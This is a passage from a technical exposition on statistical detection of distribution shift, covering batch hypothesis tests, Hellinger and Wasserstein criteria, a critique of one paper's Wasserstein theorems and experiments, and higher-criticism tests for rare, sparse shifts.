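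Choosing the region with the smallest probability under D no longer works, because D may produce inputs that never occur at test time. Suppose D puts 50% of its probability on P's region, 20% on Q's and 30% on a third region where neither P nor Q produces inputs. If the true region in H combines P's region with the third, it has probability 80% under D. A wrong candidate that combines P's region with Q's has only 70%, so the detector would choose it and miss every shifted input.

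Lee and colleagues solve this by repeating the search, each time using only the reference samples that earlier rounds may have gotten wrong. They then accept only points that lie in every region found. In the example, the second round uses only reference samples inside the wrong candidate. Among these samples, the true region has the lower probability, and its intersection with the wrong candidate is exactly P's region.

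### Which assumptions can data confirm?

Some assumptions can be checked without a statistical test. The format of the data shows whether the number of possible inputs is finite, and a mathematician can work out the VC dimension of a list of regions. Neither check shows whether P's true region is on the list.

Training data can refute some assumptions about P. A density on the line with a slope of at most 10 cannot exceed √10, or about 3.2, so an interval of width 0.01 contains at most 3.2% of P. If 200 out of 1,000 readings fall in one such interval, the assumed slope limit is almost certainly wrong. But no finite training set can confirm the limit, since the sample could have missed a much narrower gap or spike. Convexity of the support is even harder to test. If half the readings lie below 0.1 and half above 0.9, the support may still be all of [0, 1], with very little probability in between.

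The gap τ, the smoothness of Q and the limit relative to a reference distribution are all assumptions about Q, so training data can't confirm or refute them. A few known shifted inputs would help, because finding one within τ of a training input proves that the assumed gap is too large. However many of them lie farther away, they can't confirm the gap, because the next Q may come closer to the training data.

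In the gap example, a bound on P's support is the safest assumption to get wrong, because readings from P outside the expected range cause false alarms that show up on held-out training data. If the assumed gap is too large, the detector accepts shifted inputs, but its false positive rate on held-out data is no worse.

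## How much does a batch of test inputs help?

The assumptions of the previous section allow a detector to judge inputs one at a time. If several inputs share a source, an engineer can wait for all of them before deciding, and can then detect shifts that no single input reveals. Suppose a batch contains m independent inputs, either all from P or all from Q. (Batches in which only some inputs are shifted are harder.)

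### Known P and Q

The Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to batches as well as to single inputs. Because the inputs are independent, the likelihood ratio of a batch is the product L(x₁)L(x₂)…L(xₘ), and the best test flags the batch when this product is above a threshold.

Let P be N(0, 1) and Q be N(0.5, 1), a shift of half a standard deviation. The product then depends only on the average of the batch. That average has a standard deviation of 1/√m, so the shift amounts to 0.5√m of its standard deviations. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best test flags averages above 1.645/√m, and its power is

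Φ(0.5√m − 1.645).

If inputs are normally distributed with unit variance, a one-sided test at the 5% level detects a mean shift of 0.5 with 13% power from a single input, 47% from 10 inputs, 95% from 44 and 99.96% from 100. For a mean shift of μ, the test needs about (3.29/μ)² inputs to reach 95% power, so a shift of 0.05 requires about 4,330.

For most other pairs of distributions, the total variation distance between whole batches is hard to compute. The Hellinger distance is more convenient. Its square is

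H²(P, Q) = 2 − 2B, where B = ∫ √(p(x)q(x)) dx.

B is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. For batches of m independent inputs, B becomes Bᵐ. The smallest possible sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate lies between 1 − √(1 − B²ᵐ) and Bᵐ.

Since B = 1 − H²/2, Bᵐ lies between 1 − mH²/2 and exp(−mH²/2). The sum of the error rates therefore tends to 0 if mH² grows without bound, and to 1 if mH² tends to 0. Flagging batches at random also gives a sum of 1.

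For any fixed Q other than P, H² is a positive constant, so a large enough batch always succeeds. The criterion is more useful for finding which shifts a batch of a given size can detect. In the normal example, B is 0.969 and H² is 0.062, so mH² is about 2.7 at m = 44. The smallest sum of error rates is between 3% and 25% according to the bounds, and its exact value is 10%. For the graded scans, B is 0.55, so ten scans bring the sum below 0.3%.

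*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the same criterion in terms of sample size. An error below 1/10 requires 1/H² inputs, up to a constant factor.

Two shifts with the same total variation distance can require very different batch sizes. Suppose P contains only frontal X-rays, while 10% of Q's scans are side views and the rest follow P. The total variation distance is 0.1, and flagging any batch that contains a side view reaches 95% power with 29 scans and no false alarms. Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by 0.25 standard deviations also gives a distance of about 0.1, but the best test then needs 174 inputs for 95% power at a 5% false positive rate.

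The batch size also depends on the required error rates. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, note that it is roughly log(1/error) divided by H² when both kinds of error count equally, and show that this formula can be far off when one error has to be much rarer than the other. For example, a monitor that checks thousands of batches a day might allow only one false alarm per million batches. The 29 scans in the example above still suffice, because P never produces a side view. But if P contains 10% side views and Q contains none, the evidence for a shift is the absence of side views, and a batch of m scans from P lacks them with probability 0.9ᵐ. Keeping false alarms that rare then takes about 130 scans, although H² is the same.

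These calculations all assume that the inputs in a batch are independent. Suppose each pair has a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because the same machine took all the scans that day. The average of 44 inputs then has a standard deviation of 0.27 instead of 0.15, and a cutoff chosen for independent inputs would flag 18% of batches from P rather than 5%.

### Unknown Q

If the engineer does not know Q, a larger batch can still help in two ways. A test's power may tend to 1 against each fixed Q as the batch grows, at a rate that depends on Q. Or the test may have uniform power, meaning that a single batch size gives it high power against every Q in some class.

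Power against each fixed Q is easy to get. For inputs on a line, a version of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of the batch below each value x with the probability that P assigns to readings below x, and flags the batch if the largest difference exceeds √(ln(2/α)/(2m)). As m grows, this cutoff shrinks to zero, while the largest difference tends to a positive number for any fixed Q other than P.

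How many inputs this takes depends heavily on Q. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and let Q have the density 1 + sin(2πjx) for some whole number j. This density has j peaks, and the total variation distance between P and Q is 1/π, or about 0.32, for every j. But the largest difference between their cumulative probabilities is only 1/(πj), because neighbouring peaks and troughs cancel out. By this argument, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is guaranteed at least 95% power with about 73j² inputs, which is 73 for one peak and 730,000 for a hundred.

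Sometimes not knowing Q only slightly increases the number of inputs needed. If the mean of a normal distribution may shift by half a standard deviation either up or down, 52 inputs give 95% power, compared with 44 when the direction is known. In 10,000 dimensions, however, a shift of the same size in an unknown direction requires about 1,900 inputs, using a test that flags a batch if its average is far from the origin. If the shift is four standard deviations, the same test reaches 95% power with a batch of 30, while a single input gives a guaranteed power of only about 6%.

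### Uniform power over k categories

Suppose each input belongs to one of k categories and the engineer knows P exactly. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) defines identity testing as the task of distinguishing P from every Q at a total variation distance of at least ε. For fixed error rates, the number of inputs needed in the worst case is of order

√k/ε²,

as *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (2017) reports. Estimating Q itself to within ε would take on the order of k/ε² inputs.

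To see where the square root comes from, let P be uniform over 10,000 categories. Let Q make half of them 1.5 times as likely and the other half 0.5 times as likely, so that ε = 0.25. A batch of 2,000 inputs leaves about 82% of the categories unseen, so the individual counts provide very little evidence. But the batch contains about two million pairs of inputs. Under P, about 200 pairs share a category, with a standard deviation of 14. Under Q, about 250 do. A test that flags batches with more than 223 matching pairs has a false positive rate of about 5% and a power of about 95%, and it doesn't require knowing which categories are more likely under Q.

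Much smaller batches cannot work. We can construct a Q by dividing the categories into 5,000 pairs and tossing a coin for each pair to decide which category becomes more likely. If no two inputs fall in the same pair, the batch has the same distribution as one from P, because each coin is equally likely to have landed either way. With 30 inputs, the chance that any two share a pair is at most 8.7%. The average power over all the possible Qs is therefore at most 5% + 8.7%, so no test can guarantee power above about 14%.

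A uniform P is the hardest case. *Hypothesis Testing For High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) reviews a result by Gregory and Paul Valiant that replaces √k with approximately (Σ p^(2/3))^(3/2), where p ranges over the categories' probabilities under P. If P is spread evenly over only 100 of the 10,000 categories, this quantity is 10 instead of 100, so a tenth as many inputs suffice. Balakrishnan and Wasserman also warn that the traditional chi-squared and likelihood ratio tests can have poor power when there are many categories.

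In practice, the engineer has to learn P from n training inputs. *Testing Closeness With Unequal Sized Samples* (Bhattacharya and Valiant, 2015) shows how the number of training inputs affects the number of test inputs needed. For a fixed ε and ignoring constant factors, about k^(2/3) training inputs and the same number of test inputs are enough, which is 464 of each for 10,000 categories. With k training inputs, a batch of order √k is enough, the same as if P were known. More test inputs cannot always make up for a lack of training data. In the example of a mean shift of 0.5, an engineer who estimates P's mean from 500 training inputs needs a batch of 48, compared with 44 if the mean is known. With only 40 training inputs, the same test cannot reach 95% power however large the batch is.

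### Continuous distributions

If P is continuous, the number of categories has no limit, and no test can have uniform power over all distant Qs. Balakrishnan and Wasserman attribute this result to Lucien Le Cam and Andrew Barron.

The argument with paired categories shows that no batch size is enough to detect every shift of a given size. Suppose P is uniform on [0, 1] and the interval is divided into K equal cells. In each cell, a coin toss picks one half, where the density is raised to 1.5, and the density in the other half is lowered to 0.5. The resulting distribution Q is always at a distance of 0.25 from P. A batch of m inputs carries information about the shift only if two of them fall in the same cell, which happens with probability at most m²/(2K). With 1,000 inputs and a billion cells, this is 0.05%, so for any test with a 5% false positive rate, there is a Q of this kind that the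 test detects with probability at most 5.05%. The same bound holds for a larger batch if the number of cells is increased enough.

This is consistent with the earlier result that unlimited test data always reveal a shift. For each Q with a fixed number of cells, some batch size is large enough, but no single batch size is large enough for all of them.

Limiting how quickly Q's density can change restores uniform power. For a uniform P on [0, 1] and densities with a bounded slope, Balakrishnan and Wasserman report that the smallest distance ε detectable with m inputs is of order m^(−2/5). This agrees with the batch size of order √k/ε² for k categories, because about 1/ε cells are enough to see a shift of size ε, and setting k = 1/ε gives a batch size of order ε^(−5/2). Halving ε requires about 5.7 times as many inputs, compared with four times for a known mean shift.

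Much smaller error rates need still more data. Barron (1989) proves in *Uniformly Powerful Goodness of Fit Tests* that for the error rates to fall exponentially with m for every Q that differs from P by a fixed amount on a partition of the input space, the number of cells that matter under P must be at most of order m. The matching-pairs test achieves error rates of 5% with far fewer inputs than categories, but no test can make its errors exponentially small with so few inputs.

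### The Wasserstein distance

Total variation treats all differences alike. A sensor stuck at 0.500001 is at distance 1 from a sensor stuck at 0.5, just like a sensor stuck at 900. The Wasserstein distance also measures how far apart the values are. One can think of P as a pile of sand and of Q as the shape the pile should take. The distance is then the smallest average distance that the sand has to travel. Formally,

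W_p(P, Q) = min (E‖X − Y‖^p)^(1/p),

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing draws X from P with draws Y from Q, and p ≥ 1 determines how heavily long moves count. For two normal distributions that differ only in their means, it equals the difference between the means. If dark, medium and bright scans have the values 0, 1 and 2, then W₁ between the two hospitals is 1.45 grades. Unlike total variation, the Wasserstein distance depends on the units.

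Hallin, Mordant and Segers (2020), in *Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit Tests Based on Wasserstein Distance*, test whether a batch came from a known P by computing the Wasserstein distance between the batch and P. They flag the batch if the distance exceeds a cutoff, which they find by simulating many batches from P. They prove that as the batch size m grows, the power tends to 1 against every fixed Q, in any number of dimensions, as long as P has a finite p-th moment. The distance between P and a batch drawn from P tends to zero, so the cutoff does too, while the distance for a batch from Q tends to W(P, Q), which is positive. The proof doesn't depend on how fast these quantities converge.

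Caron and colleagues also try to say how far Q must be from P to detect the difference with a batch of size m. Their statistic is √m times the Wasserstein distance W between the batch and a model of P, and they allow Q to change with m. They state four theorems about the test's power in terms of how √m·W(P, Q) behaves. Here λ is the cutoff, and c is a positive constant that depends on p and on how concentrated Q is.

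| √m·W(P, Q) | Claimed power |
|---|---|
| Grows without bound | Tends to 1 |
| Is at least Δ, where Δ ≥ λ | At least 1 − exp(−c(Δ − λ)²) |
| Tends to a constant a below λ | At most exp(−c(λ − a)²) |
| Tends to 0 | At most α in the limit |

This picture is broadly right for normal distributions on a line that differ only in their means. W then equals μ, and the power of the best test at α = 5% is Φ(√m·W − 1.645), which tends to 1 in the first row and to 5% in the last. For small mean shifts, H is about half of W, so the Wasserstein and Hellinger criteria agree, but for other shifts they can disagree completely.

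### How far a batch strays from its own distribution

To prove the claim in the first row, Caron and colleagues use the triangle inequality. Write Q̂ for the distribution that puts equal weight on each of the m inputs in a batch from Q. Then

√m·W(P, Q̂) ≥ √m·W(P, Q) − √m·W(Q, Q̂).

If the last term stays bounded as m grows, the left side must grow without bound whenever √m·W(P, Q) does. They assert that the last term stays bounded but do not prove it.

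In general, W₁(Q, Q̂) does not shrink as fast as 1/√m. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives its typical size for distributions on the unit cube in d dimensions. It is at most of order 1/√m in one dimension, √(log m/m) in two and m^(−1/d) in three or more, and these rates cannot be improved in general. Multiplied by √m, the error can therefore grow slowly in two dimensions and as fast as m^(1/2 − 1/d) in three or more. At that rate, going from 100 inputs to a million multiplies the scaled error by about 4.6 in three dimensions and about 91 in 100 dimensions.

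The assumption can fail even on a line if p = 2. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that for discrete distributions the error is generally of order m^(−1/(2p)). Suppose a sensor reads 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10,000 readings, the number of ones typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so 0.005 of the probability has to move a distance of 1. W₁ is then 0.005, but W₂ is √0.005, or about 0.07. Only √m·W₁ stays bounded as m grows. It is 0.5 for both 100 and 10,000 readings, while √m·W₂ rises from 2.2 to 7.

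The error for high-dimensional data sometimes shrinks faster than these rates suggest. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017) shows that the rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates. For example, if images vary along only five directions, the relevant d is 5 rather than the number of pixels. Even then, the error multiplied by √m grows with m.

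With enough dimensions, the theorem itself is false, not only its proof. The construction with random halves gives a counterexample if we divide a ten-dimensional unit cube into m³ small cubes. Each has a side of m^(−0.3), and W(P, Q) is of the same order, since the extra probability in one half of each small cube has to move to the other half. So √m·W is of order m^0.2, which grows without bound. Yet the chance that any two of the m inputs fall in the same small cube is at most 1/(2m). So for any test, we can choose a Q for each m such that the test's power exceeds its false positive rate by at most 1/(2m). The result of Hallin and colleagues still holds, because it concerns a Q that stays fixed as m grows.

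The bounds in the second and third rows have a related problem. They rely on a theorem by Bolley, Guillin and Villani that bounds the probability that W(Q, Q̂) exceeds a given distance. The theorem requires a minimum batch size, which rises as the distance shrinks. Caron and colleagues apply it to a distance proportional to 1/√m without checking this requirement. At that distance, the minimum batch size grows faster than m in high dimensions.

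The upper bound in the third row fails for continuous distributions in three or more dimensions. The cutoff λ must grow with m, because even a batch from P differs from P by at least order m^(−1/d), so the bound exp(−c(λ − a)²) tends to zero. But if P is a standard normal distribution and Q shifts its mean by 0.1/√m, the total variation distance between whole batches is 0.04 for every m. Any test that flags 5% of batches from P must then flag at least 1% of batches from Q, so its power cannot tend to zero.

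### A shift with a tiny Wasserstein distance

Caron and colleagues conclude that when √m·W tends to 0, the problem is not identifiable and no test can have high power. In their proof, they state that Q must then equal P. But two distributions can get closer in Wasserstein distance and still be easy to tell apart.

The waves from earlier are an example. Let P be uniform on [0, 1], and for a batch of size m let Q have the density 1 + sin(2πmx), with as many peaks as there are inputs. Probability only has to move from each peak to the neighbouring trough, so

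W₁(P, Q) = 1/(2πm) and √m·W₁(P, Q) = 1/(2π√m),

which tends to 0. The total variation distance stays at 1/π, and H² stays at about 0.2, so mH² grows without bound and the Hellinger criterion promises nearly error-free testing.

Counting the inputs that fall where the sine is positive is enough to distinguish Q from P. On average, half do under P and 82% do under Q. With 30 inputs, flagging the batch when the count is at least 20 gives a false positive rate of 4.9% and a power of 99%.

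This test can work even if the engineer knows only that there are between 1 and 1,000 peaks. With 100 inputs, the engineer can repeat the count for each possible number of peaks and flag the batch if any count reaches 70. The false positive rate is then at most 4%, and the power is above 99%.

Caron and colleagues are right about their own statistic in this example. For large m, the Wasserstein test flags only about 5% of these batches because it is barely sensitive to such short moves, not because the data are insufficient to detect them.

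They also interpret the first theorem as showing that a shift is identifiable when P and Q asymptotically do not overlap. Overlap limits what one can learn from a single input, but with a fixed Q it only affects how large the batch has to be. For example, two normal distributions with means of 0 and 0.5 overlap everywhere, yet 100 inputs are enough to distinguish them almost perfectly.

### The two experiments

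Caron and colleagues' first experiment does use batches. They generated 500 training inputs, each with 100 features that depended on two hidden factors. The factors followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6. They fitted a factor model to 80% of the data to estimate the hidden factors from the features, and used the remaining 20% to set the cutoffs. They repeated this over several splits. They then tested 100 batches. Half came from P, and in the other half they shifted the factors' mean by between 0 and 1 standard deviation.

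They compared the Wasserstein distance with the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences. As the shift grew, the AUC reached about 95% for all three. This is evidence that larger shifts are easier to detect, but it gives no reason to prefer the Wasserstein distance.

The paper doesn't state the batch size, so the 95% is hard to judge. If both factors shift by one standard deviation and the engineer can observe them directly, the best test has an AUC of 0.79 with one input and 0.96 with five. Reaching 95% would be close to the best possible for batches of five but unimpressive for batches of 100.

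The experiment also avoids the difficulty that undermines the proofs. Caron and colleagues assumed that the factors were normally distributed, so they could use a formula for the distance between two normal distributions, which requires only their means and covariances, rather than compare the raw inputs in a batch with P. The errors in estimating the means and covariances shrink as 1/√m in any fixed number of dimensions. Assuming a particular form for the distributions is a legitimate way to make small batches useful, but the test can then miss any shift that leaves the mean and covariance unchanged.

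The other experiment is the earlier one with MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing. All four detectors score an image using the ten digit probabilities the classifier assigns to it.

| Detector | AUC | Power | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 79.9% | 63.9% | 4.0% |
| Entropy | 84.8% | 75.4% | 5.6% |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 84.5% | 74.8% | 5.7% |
| Wasserstein distance | 85.3% | 75.8% | 5.2% |

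The last two detectors measure how far an image's ten probabilities are from being equal. They judge each image separately instead of comparing a batch with the training distribution, so their results don't depend on m and neither support nor contradict the theorems about batches.

The Wasserstein detector's advantage over entropy is also small, at half a percentage point of AUC. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of the ten probabilities from the uniform distribution is ln 10 minus their entropy, so a detector using the divergence in that direction would rank the images exactly as entropy does. The 0.3-point difference between the Kullback-Leibler and entropy detectors must come from using the divergence in the other direction or from an implementation detail, and either could matter as much as the choice of distance.

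For MNIST, √m·W grows without bound, because the two image collections stay the same as m grows and W is therefore constant. Caron and colleagues nevertheless cite MNIST as an example of the intermediate case, in which √m·W tends to a constant. Batches would make the problem easy. If the images in a batch are independent and the error rates in the table hold, running the Wasserstein detector on five images and flagging the batch when at least two trigger it would lower the false positive rate from 5.2% to 2.4% and raise the power from 75.8% to 98.6%.

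## How rare can shifted inputs be and still be detected?

The batches in the previous section came entirely from P or entirely from Q, but often only a few test inputs are shifted. For example, a blood sample may contain a few tumour cells among millions of other cells (Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal, 2024, *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*). The task is to decide whether m test inputs come from P or from the mixture (1 − δ)P + δQ. As δ shrinks, m has to grow, at a rate that depends on where Q puts its probability.

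### How mixing weakens the evidence

Mixing shrinks the total variation distance from P by the factor δ, as the first section showed. Another measure, the chi-squared divergence, shrinks by δ². For Q and P it is

χ² = ∫ (q(x) − p(x))²/p(x) dx,

which is also the variance of the likelihood ratio L(x) when x comes from P. Replacing Q with the mixture replaces q − p with δ(q − p), and squaring the difference turns δ into δ². For the graded scans, χ² is 13.5 if all scans come from the second hospital and 0.00135 if only 1% do.

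The chi-squared divergence determines how many inputs a test needs if Q overlaps P and χ² is finite. Suppose the engineer knows both distributions and averages L(x) − 1 over the batch. If all inputs come from P, this average has mean 0 and standard deviation √(χ²/m). If a share δ comes from Q, its mean is δχ², and for small δ its standard deviation hardly changes. A test with a 5% false positive rate and 95% power needs the two means to be 3.29 standard deviations apart, so

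m ≈ 10.8/(δ²χ²).

Gaucher and colleagues prove a version of this for large batches. A test of the mean follows the same pattern. If P is N(0, 1) and Q is N(1, 1), the mixture's mean is δ, and the average of m inputs has a standard deviation of about 1/√m.

| Prevalence δ | Inputs needed by a test of the mean |
|---|---|
| 100% | 11 |
| 10% | 1,080 |
| 1% | 108,000 |
| 0.1% | 10.8 million |

(The mixture is slightly more spread out than P, which raises the figure for 10% to about 1,130.)

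A better test reduces the number of inputs needed only by a constant factor. Here χ² is e − 1, or 1.72, so the likelihood ratio test needs roughly 63,000 inputs at δ = 1% instead of 108,000. For any test, the number needed grows at least as fast as 1/δ², because the chi-squared divergence between whole batches of m inputs is (1 + δ²χ²)ᵐ − 1, and the total variation distance is at most half the square root of this. With 580 inputs at δ = 1%, the distance is at most 0.16, so a test with a 5% false positive rate has at most 21% power.

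As in the Toronto hospital data, a shorter window helps if the shifted inputs arrive together. If 1,000 of them are scattered among 100,000 inputs, the average moves by 3.2 of its standard deviations. If they all arrive within one stretch of 10,000, the average of that stretch moves by 10 of its own standard deviations.

### When P cannot produce the shifted inputs

If P and Q have disjoint supports and the engineer knows P, a single input from outside P's support proves that the batch is shifted. A batch of m inputs contains at least one from Q with probability 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ, which reaches 95% at about m = 3/δ. At δ = 0.1%, detection takes about 3,000 inputs, compared with 10.8 million for the shift in the mean.

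If only part of Q lies outside P's support, the number of inputs the test needs depends on how common inputs from that part are. In the earlier example, side views make up 10% of Q's scans and none of P's, so at δ = 0.1% one scan in 10,000 is a side view, and the test needs 30,000 scans.

Any test needs at least on the order of 1/δ inputs, however strong the shift. Ligo, Moustakides and Veeravalli (2015), in *Detecting Sparse Mixtures*, point out that a batch from the mixture may contain no shifted inputs, in which case it looks exactly like a batch from P. A test with a 5% false positive rate therefore needs at least 2.94/δ inputs to reach 95% power.

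Learning P's support from data makes this harder, because the chance of a false alarm grows with the size of the batch. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 3,000 inputs below 5%, the detector's false positive rate must be below about 0.0017%. For readings in [0, 1] with a known gap of 0.1 between the supports, about 220,000 training readings are enough to guarantee this under the earlier bound.

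The required batch size can also grow at a rate between 1/δ and 1/δ². Suppose P has density 3x² on [0, 1] and Q is uniform there. Both can produce any reading in that range, but readings near 0 are so much rarer under P that χ² is infinite. A test can flag the batch if any reading falls below a cutoff that decreases as the batch grows. For 5% false alarms and 95% power, it needs about 22,000 readings at δ = 1% and 700,000 at δ = 0.1%. Making the shifted inputs ten times rarer therefore multiplies the batch size by about 32, rather than by 10 or 100. Gaucher and colleagues describe this transition in general terms. Detection depends on how much of Q falls in regions where P would produce only about one of the m inputs.

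### Rare but strong shifts

A shift of one standard deviation leaves most shifted inputs well within P's usual range. If they lie further out, a test can detect them from the tail of the batch even when it can't from the average. Yuri Ingster found the exact limit of detection in 1997, and Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, found a simple test that reaches it without needing the size of the shift or the fraction of inputs that are shifted.

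Let P be N(0, 1) and Q be N(μ, 1), with

δ = m^(−β) and μ = √(2r log m),

where log is the natural logarithm. A larger β makes the shifted inputs rarer, and a larger r makes them stronger. Tying both to m keeps the problem hard as the batch grows.

The expected number of shifted inputs is m^(1−β). If β is below ½, there are more than √m of them, and the batch average reveals them even if μ shrinks to zero, as long as μ stays well above m^(β−½). If β is above ½, the average can't detect shifts of this size. But if r is above 1, the shifted inputs typically exceed √(2 log m), which is roughly the largest value among m draws from P, so detection is easy. The interesting cases have β between ½ and 1 and r between 0 and 1.

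In this range, the presence of shifted inputs is detectable if

- r > β − ½, when β is at most ¾
- r > (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above ¾.

As m grows, the sum of the best test's two error rates tends to 0 above this detection boundary and to 1 below it, which is no better than random guessing.

The boundary comes from counting the inputs above a cutoff, which we can write as √(2s log m). Ignoring factors that grow only like powers of log m, the count works as follows:

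1. P produces about m^(1−s) inputs above the cutoff, and this number varies by about m^((1−s)/2).
2. If s is above r, Q adds about m^(1−β−(√s−√r)²).
3. The excess, measured in standard deviations, is therefore m raised to the power (1 + s)/2 − β − (√s − √r)².

When r is below ¼, this exponent is largest at s = 4r, where it equals r − (β − ½), so it is positive exactly when r exceeds β − ½. At s = 4r the cutoff is 2μ, so the best evidence lies twice as far out as a typical shifted input. Few shifted inputs get that far, but inputs from P become rare even faster as the cutoff rises. When r is ¼ or more, 2μ is beyond anything P is likely to produce, so there is no reason to raise the cutoff above √(2 log m). That cutoff corresponds to s = 1, which gives the second formula.

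With m = 1,000,000 inputs and β = 0.6, δ is 0.025%, so about 251 inputs are shifted. The boundary is at r = 0.1, a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. At that shift, a test of the average has only 11% power at a 5% false positive rate.

But the boundary describes the limit of infinitely many inputs, and a million is still far from that limit. P alone produces about 337 inputs above the cutoff of 3.4, twice the shift, with a standard deviation of 18, and the shifted inputs add only 11. Even the likelihood ratio test, which uses the whole batch and is given both δ and μ, has only about 27% power. Ligo and colleagues simulated the same batch size and prevalence with a shift of 2.3, and the likelihood ratio test reached 88% power.

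### Higher criticism

The likelihood ratio test requires β and r, which an engineer rarely knows. Donoho and Jin's alternative builds on a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young researcher runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a colleague explains that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average. Tukey proposed measuring this difference in standard deviations, which gives about −0.4 here, and called this second check "higher criticism".

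Donoho and Jin make the same comparison at every significance level and keep the largest result. For each test input x, compute the p-value, the probability that a draw from P exceeds x. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest as p₁, p₂, …, pₘ. The statistic is

HC = max √m (i/m − pᵢ)/√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

with the maximum over the smaller half of the p-values. Each term compares the share of inputs beyond some cutoff with the share P predicts, so the test doesn't have to know which cutoff is best. The table shows why this matters, using the same million inputs with a shift of 3.

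| Cutoff | Inputs expected from P alone | Expected excess | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 125 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 22,750 | 206 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 125 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 32 | 40 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

Trying every cutoff only slightly raises the value needed for significance. Under P, the statistic grows like √(2 log log m), which is 2.3 for a million inputs and 2.5 for ten billion. Above the detection boundary, the excess at the best cutoff grows like a power of m, so it eventually exceeds the value needed. Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism therefore detects the shift everywhere above the boundary.

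Even above the boundary, detection can require a very large number of inputs. For example, with β = ½ and r = 0.05, they calculate that the expected excess at the best cutoff is only 2.3 standard deviations with ten billion inputs.

The smallest p-value can also produce a huge statistic by chance. Simulations with 125,000 inputs in Donoho and Jin's (2014) review of the method, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, give a cutoff of 31.5 for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Ignoring p-values below 1/m lowers the cutoff to 5.0. When the shift is weak, this discards little of the evidence, which is then in the larger p-values.

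A simpler test flags the batch if its largest input is too large. It reaches the detection boundary when β is ¾ or more, but for β = 0.6 it needs a shift above 1.9 instead of 1.7. In simulations by Ligo and colleagues, the tests differed more at realistic batch sizes. With a million inputs, a shift of 2.3 and a 5% false positive rate, the likelihood ratio test missed 12% of shifted batches, higher criticism 55% and the largest-input test 70%. Higher criticism is optimal only in that it has the same boundary as the best test. Not knowing δ and μ still greatly reduces power near that boundary, but it matters less for stronger shifts. With 1,000 inputs, about 16 of them shifted by 3 standard deviations, higher criticism missed 2.5% of batches and the likelihood ratio test 0.4%.

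The results extend beyond normal distributions. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) derives the boundary for a general class of mixtures and shows that higher criticism reaches it under mild conditions. But higher criticism uses p-values, which require a single number per input. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether higher criticism can be adapted to give optimal tests for multivariate data. An engineer monitoring images would have to reduce each one to a score first, which can hide a shift.

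### Detecting presence and picking out individuals

An engineer may know that a batch contains shifted inputs without being able to tell which ones they are. Suppose a detector flags every input that scores above √(2s log m). It produces about m^(1−s) false alarms, and the batch contains m^(1−β) shifted inputs. The cutoff s must exceed β for false alarms to be a vanishing share of the flags, and it must be below r for the detector to miss only a vanishing share of the shifted inputs. Both conditions can hold only if r > β.

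With a million inputs and β = 0.6, this means a shift of about 4.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.7 for detecting that shifted inputs are present. Finding every shifted input without any false alarms would require a shift of about 8.6 in the limit, because the smallest shifted input would have to exceed the largest input from P.

The next table compares the two tasks at the same batch size. The cutoff for picking out individual shifted inputs is the one that gives the fewest mistakes when δ and μ are known.

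| Shift | Power of the best batch test at α = 5% | Shifted inputs flagged, out of 251 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 27% | 0 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 88% | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 26 | 10 |
| 4.1 | over 99.9% | 128 | 23 |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 238 | 6 |

At a shift of 3, the engineer can be practically certain that the batch contains shifted inputs, but can find only a tenth of them. At a shift of 4.1, the detector still misses about half, because 4.1 is also a boundary that holds only in the limit.

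### When P is known only from data

Higher criticism needs exact p-values, which require knowing P. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, replaces P with a sample from it that is at least as large as the test batch and grows in proportion to it. Huang's test compares the two samples at every cutoff. Huang proves that this test reaches the same detection boundary for normal distributions and several related families, when the shift is upward and β is above ½.

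The boundary stays the same because the training sample adds noise of the same order as the test batch does. In the example with a shift of 3, an engineer with a million training inputs would see an excess of 5.0 standard deviations at the cutoff of 4, instead of 7.1. With 10,000 training inputs, fewer than one would be expected above that cutoff, so the sample would be of very little use for estimating how many to expect in the test batch.

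As with fully shifted batches, more test inputs can't make up for too few training inputs. If an engineer estimates P's mean from 10,000 training inputs, a test for a shift of one standard deviation can't reach 95% power for δ below about 3.3%, however large the batch. At δ = 1%, reaching that power takes more than 108,000 training inputs as well as a large batch.

One can also compute a conformal p-value for each test input, based on the share of training inputs that look at least as unusual. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that each p-value is valid on its own, but that they depend on one another because they share a training sample. An unlucky sample makes many of them too small at once, so the usual cutoffs for higher criticism no longer apply. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026)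 accounts for the dependence by simulating the cutoff.

Without any training data, the engineer can still test for an upward shift if P is symmetric around zero. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) studies this case. One such test checks whether the inputs farthest from zero are mostly positive. In the simulations with a shift of 2.3, it missed 60% of the batches, only slightly more than higher criticism, which used the exact P.

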